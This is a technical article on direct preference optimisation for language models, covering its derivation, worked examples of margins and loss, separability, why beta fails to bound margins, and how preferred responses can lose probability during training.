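# Robustness of direct preference optimisation to separable preference data and overfitting

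## What does direct preference optimisation do, and what would it mean for it to overfit?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler way to pursue the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a separate model of people's preferences and then uses that model to train the language model.

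DPO spread through open-source work in late 2023 and is still used in 2026. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert finds it in the training recipes of Olmo 3, SmolLM 3 and other models from 2025, but calls it "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) explain why it remains in use: it takes less compute than methods that sample from the model during training, it works on tasks where no program can check the answer, and it leaves a better starting point for later reinforcement learning than imitating good answers alone.

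Direct preference optimisation has a known weakness: its loss can keep falling while the model's responses get worse, especially when the two responses in each pair are easy to tell apart. "Easy to tell apart" can mean several things, and the formula for the loss makes it easier to explain both these meanings and the weakness precisely.

### Preference pairs and the two stages of RLHF

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words). In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, $\pi(y\mid x)$. RLHF usually starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating good answers. That model writes two responses to each prompt, and an annotator (a person or another language model) marks the better one.

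Turning such choices into scores takes an assumption about how annotators choose. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score $r(x,y)$ and puts the chance that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A score difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the difference, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

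The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent every set of preferences. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Each pair's scores then differ by about 1, so the scores of A and C differ by about 2, and the model implies that annotators prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they prefer A to C only 73% of the time, no set of scores reproduces all three percentages. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that the model fits if and only if the log-odds of preference, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, sum to zero around every triangle of responses. A larger network does not remove the error when this condition fails.

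In its first stage RLHF fits a reward model, a network that outputs the score, by minimising $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)$ over the preference pairs, with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response. In the second stage, reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

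averaged over prompts. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved away from it. In words: let the policy write responses, note for each one how many times more probable it is now than under the reference model, take the logarithm, and average. The result is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The setting $\beta$ is the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for charging it: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

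### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

The second stage normally means sampling from the policy throughout training. DPO avoids this because the penalised objective has an exact solution on paper.

Start by moving the penalty inside the average. The policy then maximises the average, over its own responses, of the score $r(x,y)$ minus $\beta$ times the difference $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum:

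$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x) - \log\tilde\pi(y\mid x)\big], \qquad \tilde\pi(y\mid x) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

Here $\tilde\pi$ is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$. Those products do not sum to one, so divide them by their total, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, to get a proper probability distribution:

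$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. This policy depends strongly on $\beta$. When one response scores a point higher than another, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) at $\beta=0.1$ and by 2.7 at $\beta=1$.

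Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because the sum runs over every possible response. The way round is to solve the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

Now put this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. The two responses answer the same prompt, so both scores contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of the optimal policy and the reference model. The last step replaces $\pi^*$ with the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its parameters, and looks for the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. The score of a response has now become its implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y)$. This is $\beta$ times the change in the response's log-probability from the reference model, $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid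 x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big)\Big].$$

The margin $m$ is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The loss for a single pair is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, the logistic regression loss.

DPO has a large practical advantage over RLHF because it requires fewer models. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), RLHF with the standard reinforcement learning algorithm loads four models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a "critic" that estimates future reward. DPO needs only the policy and the reference model, and Lambert adds that developers can compute the reference model's log-probabilities in advance and store them.

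The RLHF objective includes a KL divergence term computed on responses that the policy generates, but the DPO loss has no such term. It compares the policy with the reference model only on the two responses in each pair, and $\beta$ appears only as a multiplier inside the margin.

### One pair in numbers

Consider a hypothetical example with one preference pair and $\beta=0.1$. The reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38, so the rejected response is somewhat more likely under that model. The table shows the policy before training, when it equals the reference model, and three invented policies that training might produce.

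| Policy | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Implicit reward, chosen | Implicit reward, rejected | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| A | −35 | −48 | +0.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.18 |
| B | −60 | −73 | −2.0 | −3.5 | 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.18 |
| C | −39.5 | −38.5 | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.48 |

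Under policy A, the chosen response has gained 5 units of log-probability, and multiplying this by 0.1 gives an implicit reward of 0.5. The rejected response has lost 10 units, so its implicit reward is −1.0. The margin is 0.5 − (−1.0) = 1.5, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-1.5})$ = 0.201.

The last column comes from the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters. For one pair it is

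$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[g_c - g_r\big],$$

where $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response.

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and $\sigma(-m)$ weights the update. A pair with a negative margin gets a weight above one half. The weight shrinks as the margin grows but stays above zero at every finite margin. Rafailov and colleagues found the weight important in practice because a version without it could make the model degenerate.

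Policy A is what one would hope for. Policy B has made the chosen response $e^{20}$ (nearly half a billion) times less probable than it was, so a user will in effect never see it. The two policies have the same loss and gradient weight because these depend only on the margin, which doesn't change when the same constant is subtracted from both responses' log-probabilities. The probability that policy B has taken from this pair must go to other responses, about which the pair carries no information.

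Policy C has a positive margin, so the pair counts as correctly ranked, yet the policy still gives the rejected response 2.7 times the probability of the chosen one. This can happen because the margin measures change from the reference model, which favoured the rejected response even more strongly.

Developers often track reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin. Policies A, B and C all score 100% on this pair. Wills and colleagues study the same quantity over the whole population of pairs but do not treat it as a measure of response quality because, as the table shows, the chosen response can still be less probable than the rejected one when the margin is positive, and both responses can lose probability while their ratio improves.

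### Overfitting without a reward model

Over-optimisation is simple to define in RLHF, because the reward model's score and the quality of the responses are two separate numbers. To measure it, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human annotators to label the data. They trained a proxy reward model on those labels, then optimised responses against the proxy. Pushing the proxy's score too far can lower the gold score.

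DPO has no separate proxy reward model. The 2023 paper that introduced it left open how over-optimisation would appear, and raised the possibility that a slight decline late in its own training results was an example. Later work still compares two numbers, but these are now the margin or reward accuracy and a score from a judge or benchmark that evaluates what the model writes. Curci and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" when the margin and reward accuracy rise during training without a matching gain on benchmarks.

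Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts and used GPT-4 as the outside judge. For DPO, they found little or no correlation between reward accuracy and the share of comparisons the model's summaries won. The loss did not predict that share any better.

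At least two failures fit this description, and they call for different checks. One is overfitting in the textbook sense, where margins grow on the training pairs but not on new ones. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) treats this as DPO's form of the problem and contrasts it with RLHF, where the policy explores and a reward model scores what it finds. That contrast is probably too sharp, because DPO can also learn shortcuts. If the chosen response is the longer one in nearly all training and held-out pairs, a policy that has learned only to favour length will show excellent reward accuracy on both sets, while its answers get longer but no better. Xiao and colleagues count such shortcuts through length and style as reward hacking, whether the reward model is explicit or implicit. Held-out pairs from the same source expose textbook overfitting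 but not a shortcut that works equally well on them.

DPO's overfitting is also odd because an overfitted model usually reproduces its training examples too faithfully, whereas DPO can fit every label with a policy that almost never produces the chosen responses. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point this out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. Policy B is a step towards such a policy.

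### Five meanings of "separable"

Data are separable when some rule predicts every label without error. The DPO literature uses "separable", and related words such as "distinguishable" and "easy", for at least five situations. In the last two, "rule" is meant loosely, in that a reader could tell the responses apart at a glance.

| What "separable" may mean | Example |
|---|---|
| The label is certain | Asked for 7 × 8, every annotator prefers "56" to "54". |
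| Some setting of the model's parameters ranks every pair correctly | A large model reaches a positive margin on all its training pairs, mislabelled ones included. |
| A surface feature predicts the label | The chosen response is the longer one in every pair. |
| The quality gap is large | A clear, correct proof stands against a page of nonsense. |
| The two texts are very different | Two equally good poems about rain share hardly a word. |

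How certain a preference label is depends on how much annotators agree. Wills and colleagues explain that if a share $p$ of annotators prefers one response, the expected loss is lowest when the margin in that response's favour equals the log-odds of $p$. The best margin is 1 at 73% agreement and 4.6 at 99%. At 100% it is infinite, so no finite margin is large enough. Fisch and colleagues note that preference data often have only one or a few annotations per pair. With one annotation, every label looks unanimous, even if a second annotator would have disagreed.

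Whether any setting of the parameters ranks every pair correctly depends on both the model and the dataset. The standard definition of separability, in Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, is for linear classifiers. Data are linearly separable if a single weight vector classifies every example correctly. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, extend this to DPO by treating each pair's margin as a linear function of the change in the model's parameters and assuming that one such change lifts all the margins above a fixed positive number. Preference data can be separable even when annotators disagree, because a big enough model can fit a label that most people would dispute. But no model can rank every pair correctly if the same pair appears twice with opposite labels.

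A surface feature, such as length, formatting or the identity of the model that wrote the response, is a property of the dataset as a whole. Curci and colleagues measure it by the accuracy of a classifier that uses only that feature.

The DPO loss does not include how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one in each pair. The label is the same whether the chosen response is slightly or vastly better. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists distinguishability as an aspect of data quality, alongside noise and disagreement between groups of annotators, and names DPO's failure to account for it as a key limitation.

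The difference between the two responses matters because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If both responses open with the same words, those tokens add the same amount to both sums and cancel out of the margin and the gradient. If the responses differ from the first word, nothing cancels. Sasaki and Sato give this cancellation as one reason why DPO changes comparatively few of a model's parameters.

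These properties can occur in any combination. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" differ by one word, yet the quality gap is large and the label is close to certain. The two poems about rain differ almost everywhere but are equally good, and the label is close to random, though a large model can still fit it. When a large model writes all the chosen responses and a small one writes all the rejected ones, the chosen texts may be better, longer and formatted differently. If training on such pairs goes wrong, the result alone doesn't show which of those properties caused the problem.

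## Why does the loss never tell training to stop when every preference is certain?

When all annotators agree about a preference pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so it never reaches a minimum. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact in the best-known argument that DPO tends to overfit. Later proposals such as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) still cite it against training with a single fixed $\beta$.

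### Certain preferences and infinite scores

Suppose ten annotators compare the same two responses and nine prefer the first. The average loss at margin $m$ is

$$0.9\,\log(1+e^{-m}) + 0.1\,\log(1+e^{m}).$$

The nine votes contribute a term that falls as the margin grows, and the dissenting vote contributes a term that rises. The sum is lowest at $m=\ln 9$, about 2.2, where $\sigma(m)=0.9$. If all ten annotators agree, the rising term disappears.

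| Margin | Log-ratio gap at $\beta=0.1$ | Loss if 9 of 10 agree | Loss if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2.2 | 22 | 0.325 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.507 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.000 | 0.00005 |

The log-ratio gap is the margin divided by $\beta$. It is the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's. At $\beta=0.1$, a margin of 5 means a gap of 50, or a factor of $e^{50}\approx5\times10^{21}$. Even at this finite margin, the policy will, for practical purposes, never produce the rejected response.

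Azar and colleagues reach the infinite case through the RLHF objective. If everyone prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, the Bradley-Terry model requires $\sigma(r_1-r_2)=1$, and no finite difference in scores satisfies that. Under the optimal policy, the two probabilities stand in the ratio

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi^*(y_1)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}\; e^{-(r_1-r_2)/\beta},$$

which goes to zero as the difference in scores goes to infinity. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 10 divides the exponent by 100, but an infinite exponent divided by 100 is still infinite. So the rejected response ends with probability zero at every $\beta$, although $\beta$ is supposed to set the price of leaving the reference model.

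The penalty weakens gradually as agreement approaches 100%. At $\beta=1$, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio in favour of $y_1$ by 9 when 90% of annotators agree, by 99 at 99% and by 999 at 99.9%. Because the difference in scores is the log-odds of agreement, it grows as much between 99% and 99.9% agreement as between 50% and 91%.

Small samples can make an uncertain preference look certain. If 80% of people would prefer $y_1$, the best margin is $\ln 4$, about 1.4. But about half the time, three annotators will all choose $y_1$, and the best margin on the collected data will be infinite.

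Azar and colleagues showed the effect with toy policies that choose from a short list of responses. In one experiment, they compared each pair of responses A, B and C once, with A beating B and C, and B beating C. They trained for 18,000 steps with ten random seeds, and the DPO policy put all its probability on A at every $\beta$ they tried.

A larger experiment used 1,000 equally good responses and 1,000 comparisons decided at random. The correct policy was the uniform reference model. DPO instead concentrated probability on a few responses that happened to win their comparisons, and lowered the probability of some losers to about $e^{-57}$. Raising $\beta$ did little to prevent this.

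With so few comparisons, many responses had only wins or only losses. If a group of responses has beaten outsiders at least once and never lost to them, raising the whole group's scores always lowers the loss, so no finite scores minimise it. More data can prevent this by including losses to outsiders. In a version with 100 responses, DPO's policy approached a uniform policy as Azar and colleagues increased the number of comparisons towards 1,000.

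### A whole dataset of pairs

Preference datasets for language models rarely allow this remedy, because most responses appear in only one pair. Fisch and colleagues analyse this situation by assuming that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response.

Their Proposition 1 states that every global minimiser of the DPO loss then has an infinite log-ratio gap on every training pair, for any $\beta$ above zero. This is because each pair's loss depends on two parameters that affect no other pair's loss, so training can reduce each loss without increasing another, and each loss reaches zero only in the limit of an infinite gap.

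By Corollary 1, these minimisers are the policies that, in the limit, give every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response a probability above zero. With 1,000 pairs, for example, a policy has zero loss if it gives each rejected response probability zero, each chosen response $10^{-12}$, and the remaining 0.999999999 to one meaningless string. A policy that spreads its probability over the 1,000 chosen responses has the same loss, so the objective does not favour it over the useless policy.

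Fisch and colleagues conclude that $\beta$ can slow training's approach to such a solution but cannot change which solution it approaches. They also argue that their assumptions are more realistic than they look, because annotations are few and policies have billions of parameters. The number of parameters does matter, as the next steps show. But giving each response its own parameter is a much stronger condition than having many parameters, because it rules out any generalisation from one response to another. Results on logistic regression let us drop that condition.

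### What gradient descent does on separable data

Soudry and colleagues study a linear classifier with weight vector $w$ on separable data. They flip the signs of the negatively labelled examples so that every label is positive. The margin of example $n$ is then $w\cdot x_n$, and separability means that some vector $w_*$ makes every margin positive.

No finite $w$ can then minimise the logistic loss. From any starting point, a small step in the direction of $w_*$ increases every margin and so reduces every term of the loss. Soudry and colleagues prove that gradient descent, with a small enough step size, drives the loss to zero while the length of $w$ grows without limit. They also find where it heads:

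$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t),$$

where $t$ counts the steps and $\rho(t)$ is a remainder that becomes negligible beside the first term. The vector $\hat w$ is the shortest one that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Its direction is the maximum-margin direction, the one that leaves the most room between the decision boundary and the nearest examples.

This preference for wide margins emerges without an explicit term in the loss, because each example's influence shrinks roughly as $e^{-\text{margin}}$. An example with margin 3 has about 20 times the influence of one with margin 6. If the weights double, the margins become 6 and 12, and the ratio becomes about 400. Late in training, only the examples with the smallest margins, the support vectors, still move the weights, so they alone determine the final direction.

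The length of $w$ grows without limit, but slowly. Once the formula applies, going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only doubles the length of $w$. The direction of $w$ settles even more slowly, with an error that shrinks roughly as $1/\log t$. Soudry and colleagues use this to explain why a classifier can keep improving after it has fitted every training label, even while its loss on validation data rises.

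In classification this usually helps. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that standard theory links large margins to good performance on new data. The length of $w$ is harmless there, because doubling it changes no predicted label. But a DPO policy writes text by sampling from probabilities, so the length matters as well as the direction. Doubling every log-ratio gap squares the factor by which the policy favours each chosen response over its rejected partner.

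### DPO as logistic regression

Sasaki and Sato apply the theorem to DPO through their linear approximation of the margins. Around the starting parameters $\theta_0$, the margin of pair $i$ is

$$m_i \approx \Phi_i\cdot\Delta\theta, \qquad \Phi_i = \beta\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y_r\mid x)\big],$$

with $\Delta\theta$ the total change in the parameters. No constant term appears because the policy starts out equal to the reference model. DPO is now logistic regression with $\Phi_i$ as the data and $\Delta\theta$ as the weights. If one change in the parameters can rank every pair correctly, $\Delta\theta$ grows without limit in the maximum-margin direction.

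A large model can usually find such a change. Giving every pair a margin of exactly 1 means solving $\Phi_i\cdot\Delta\theta=1$ for each pair. With 60,000 pairs and 8 billion parameters, that is 60,000 equations in 8 billion unknowns, and a solution exists as long as the vectors $\Phi_i$ are linearly independent. Swapping the labels on a pair only reverses the sign of its $\Phi_i$, which leaves the vectors independent, so a solution exists for any labels, including random ones. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) makes the same argument for linear classifiers and finds that data with far more dimensions than examples are separable with high probability.

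Contradictory labels make preference data non-separable. They include a pair that appears with opposite labels, and a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because the three margins add up to zero and so cannot all be positive. A dataset with two responses per prompt and one label per pair contains neither. Separability in this sense is therefore the normal condition of DPO training, and it does not indicate whether the labels are right or the pairs are easy for a person to judge.

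Sasaki and Sato tested whether a few pairs come to dominate training, as they should if the theorem applies. They summed each pair's gradient weight $\sigma(-m_i)$ over the whole run, then calculated the top tenth's share of the total across 1,000 pairs, which would be 10% if all the weights were equal.

| Model | Early share | Middle share | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) | 10.9% (epoch 1) | 28.8% (epoch 100) | 39.6% (epoch 1,000) |
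| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 11.0% (epoch 1) | 32.3% (epoch 100) | 43.7% (epoch 1,000) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11.2% (epoch 1) | 39.9% (epoch 2) | 43.8% (epoch 3) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.8% (epoch 1) | 41.8% (epoch 2) | 52.5% (epoch 3) |

The GPT-2 models were trained on conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the two larger models on the UltraFeedback dataset, which GPT-4 labelled. The larger models took three epochs, or passes over the training data, to reach a concentration that GPT-2 took about a thousand epochs to reach. In a smaller GPT-2 experiment with 100 pairs, Sasaki and Sato calculated that at most 14 pairs for the small model and 11 for the medium one could be support vectors of the linearised problem.

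These results fit the maximum-margin account but don't establish it. The gradient weight shrinks on any pair the policy learns easily, so hard pairs would gain a growing share of the total weight even on data that are not separable. Some of these pairs may be hard because an annotator chose the wrong response. If so, errors would make up a growing proportion of the shrinking group of pairs that dominates the late updates. Sasaki and Sato did not check the labels of the dominant pairs.

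The speed of growth also differs from the theorem's long-run formula. In the 100-pair run on GPT-2 Medium, the average difference in log-probability between chosen and rejected responses was 11.7 after one epoch, 54.0 after 100 and 128.6 after 1,000. It rose by 42 over the first hundredfold increase in training and by 75 over the next tenfold increase, whereas under logarithmic growth the second rise would have been half the first. The formula describes only the late stage of plain gradient descent on a linear model. Sasaki and Sato warn that the linear approximation may fail during the training of large models, and Soudry and colleagues note that adaptive optimisers such as Adam, a standard choice for language models, change which direction training tends towards. These caveats make forecasts of how fast margins grow unreliable, but they do not affect the claim that margins have no finite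 optimum, which depends only on separability.

### Why β does not bound the margin

If the loss has no lowest point, a run ends where its updates become too small to matter. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, works out what this implies for $\beta$. Write $\Delta$ for the log-ratio gap, so that the margin is $\beta\Delta$. The slope of the loss with respect to $\Delta$ has size $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$. Suppose that progress effectively stops once this slope falls below a tolerance $\tau$, which stands for the combined effect of noise, a shrinking learning rate and a limited number of steps. Solving for the stopping point gives

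$$\beta\Delta = \log\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\Big), \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\Big).$$

The margin thus depends on when training stops as well as on $\beta$, and it grows without bound as $\tau$ shrinks. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\tau=0.0006$, which is close to the value Kruzhilov estimated from one set of runs, the formula gives a margin of 5.1 and a log-ratio gap of 51. If $\tau$ is ten times smaller, because training is longer or less noisy, the margin rises to 7.4 and the gap to 74.

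Increasing $\beta$ has two opposing effects on the gap. It scales up the gradient, which is too weak to move the policy when $\beta$ is below $2\tau$. It also reduces the gap needed to reach a given margin. As a result, the gap peaks when $\beta$ is about $4.6\tau$ and falls on either side.

Kruzhilov trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on the HelpSteer3 preference dataset. The KL divergence from the reference model was highest at $\beta=0.002$, at 0.83 per token. It fell to 0.54 at $\beta=0.01$, and barely changed during training at the smallest values of $\beta$. These runs used plain stochastic gradient descent. With the adaptive optimiser AdamW, the weakening of updates at small $\beta$ is harder to see until $\beta$ is very small.

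$\beta$ still has some practical use, because common settings such as 0.1 lie far to the right of the peak, where a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. With the same tolerance as before, the formula gives a gap of 275 at $\beta=0.01$, 51 at 0.1 and 21 at 0.3. Kruzhilov fitted the shape of the curve with an adjustable scale, so only the pattern of these numbers is reliable. Raising $\beta$ should reduce how far the policy moves by the end of a run of fixed length, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on that movement.

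The training loss is a poor guide to how far the policy has moved. It depends only on the product $\beta\Delta$, so a run with a tenth of the $\beta$ and ten times the gap $\Delta$ has the same loss. Kruzhilov found pairs of runs with nearly identical loss curves whose KL divergence from the reference model differed several-fold.

### How much of the argument applies to real training?

Real DPO runs usually make only a few passes over the data, so none gets close to an infinite margin. The loss also flattens quickly as the margin grows. With unanimous labels, raising the margin from 5 to 10 reduces the loss by less than 0.007, and Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that beyond some point larger rewards barely lower it. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a remedy.

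This is a good reply to anyone who reads the theorems as predictions of where a run will end. It is weaker evidence that DPO is safe, because a margin of 5 already means a log-ratio gap of 50 at $\beta=0.1$. The concentration of gradient weight in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models also suggests that most pairs had reached large margins by the second or third epoch. The theorems don't establish whether such margins harm the policy, which has to be tested empirically.

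Sharing parameters across pairs does not by itself create a finite optimum. Proposition 1 assumes that the margins are completely independent, whereas in a real language model an update that increases the margin on one pair also changes the margins on others. But in the linear model all pairs share the same parameters, and the margins still grow without limit if the data are separable. A finite optimum requires either conflicting labels or a policy too restricted to rank all the pairs correctly.

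A small or tightly constrained policy may avoid infinite margins but still learn the wrong thing. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies the case where no policy in the available class can express the true reward. DPO then finds the closest reward the class can express, weighting closeness by how often each pair appears in the data. The resulting policy can reverse the true order of preference, or earn a lower average reward than the model it started from.

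The hardest objection for Azar and colleagues is that RLHF trains its reward model with the same logistic loss. If the reward model is flexible enough, the gaps between its scores on separable data should also grow without limit, and a policy optimised against infinite gaps would end up the same as DPO's. Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same optimal policy whenever the reward-model loss has a minimum. When every preference is certain, that loss has no minimum, so the theorem does not apply.

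They argue that reward models are "underfit" in practice. Developers regularise them, which keeps the scores finite, so the KL penalty in the second stage still has some effect. DPO skips the reward model and loses this protection. Fisch and colleagues add that any reward model with finite scores gives both responses some chance of being preferred, which rules out solutions that reduce a response's probability to exactly zero.

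The answer is plausible but incomplete, because a DPO run that stops early also has finite margins, and throughout training its policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. Underfitting can favour RLHF only if reward models end training with smaller score differences than DPO does. Azar and colleagues do not measure this. They train no reward model, and their experiments compare DPO with their own alternative, IPO, whose loss sets a finite target for the margin.

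Finite scores can also be far too large. A reward difference of 5 at $\beta=0.1$ makes the optimal RLHF policy favour the better response by the same factor of $e^{50}$ as a DPO margin of 5. A reward model may reach that difference more easily, since it only has to change one number per response, while DPO has to shift the log-probabilities of whole responses by a combined 50 units. If reward models keep their scores moderate, this is probably because of regularisation and early stopping, which developers can also apply to DPO.

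## Why can the preferred responses become less likely during training?

DPO can make the chosen responses less likely, as with policy B in the first worked example, because the margin still grows if the log-probability of the rejected responses falls faster. This drop in the chosen responses' probability is called likelihood displacement. The probability that the chosen and rejected responses lose goes to responses outside the data.

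In Sasaki and Sato's 100-pair run on GPT-2 Medium, the chosen and rejected log-probabilities both fell, but the difference between them grew. The table shows each log-probability separately, averaged over the pairs.

| Epoch | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

Between the first and last rows, the log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 61 and that of the rejected responses fell by 178. A fall of 61 makes a response about $10^{26}$ times less likely, but the difference that DPO optimises still grew elevenfold.

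A thousand epochs is far more than anyone uses in practice, but shorter runs can show the same pattern. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) trained four models for five or six epochs. On conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, Pythia-410M's chosen responses lost 11.9 units and its rejected responses lost 26.4. LLaMA-7B's chosen responses lost only 0.06 on the same data and gained 1.13 on UltraFeedback. So displacement is not inevitable, and its size depends on both the model and the dataset.

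A response with a log-probability of −247 already had practically no chance of appearing, so no user would notice it becoming less likely. The drop matters only if many similar responses also become less likely. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) found that the combined probability of the chosen and rejected responses fell under DPO in a small Qwen model. They infer that similar responses decline too, but they did not measure this. Mouiche and Bahi measured responses unrelated to the pair. On Pythia-410M, the log-probability of these responses fell by 27.6, more than twice as much as that of the chosen ones.

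### Two reviews that differ by one word

Fisch and colleagues work out where the probability goes in a bag-of-words model, which is simple enough to solve by hand. The model draws every word of a response from the same distribution, regardless of the surrounding words. Each word $i$ has a score $\theta_i$ and probability $p_i = e^{\theta_i} / \sum_j e^{\theta_j}$, where the sum runs over the vocabulary.

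In an invented example, the chosen response is "the film was good" and the rejected one is "the film was bad". The vocabulary has only these five words, and all scores start at zero. The gradient of a response's log-probability with respect to $\theta_i$ is the number of times word $i$ appears in it, minus $4p_i$. DPO subtracts the rejected response's gradient from the chosen one's. The $4p_i$ terms cancel because both responses have four words, and the counts for "the", "film" and "was" cancel because each word appears once in each response. Every update therefore raises the score of "good", lowers the score of "bad" by the same amount, and leaves the other three scores at zero.

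Suppose that training has brought "good" to $+\tau$ and "bad" to $-\tau$. Then

$$\pi(\text{the film was good}) = \frac{e^{\tau}}{S^4}, \qquad \pi(\text{good good good good}) = \frac{e^{4\tau}}{S^4}, \qquad S = 3 + e^{\tau} + e^{-\tau}.$$

| $\tau$ | "the film was good" | "the film was bad" | "good good good good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.20% | 0.027% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 0.060% | 0.0011% | 24% |
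| 4 | 0.0005% | 0.0000002% | 81% |

The chosen response's probability rises slightly at first and then collapses, because the response includes three words whose scores never change while "good" takes a growing share of the probability at every position. The collapse does not require an infinite margin. At $\tau=4$ the log-ratio gap is 8, which is a margin of only 0.8 at $\beta=0.1$, and the chosen response is already about 320 times less likely than at the start.

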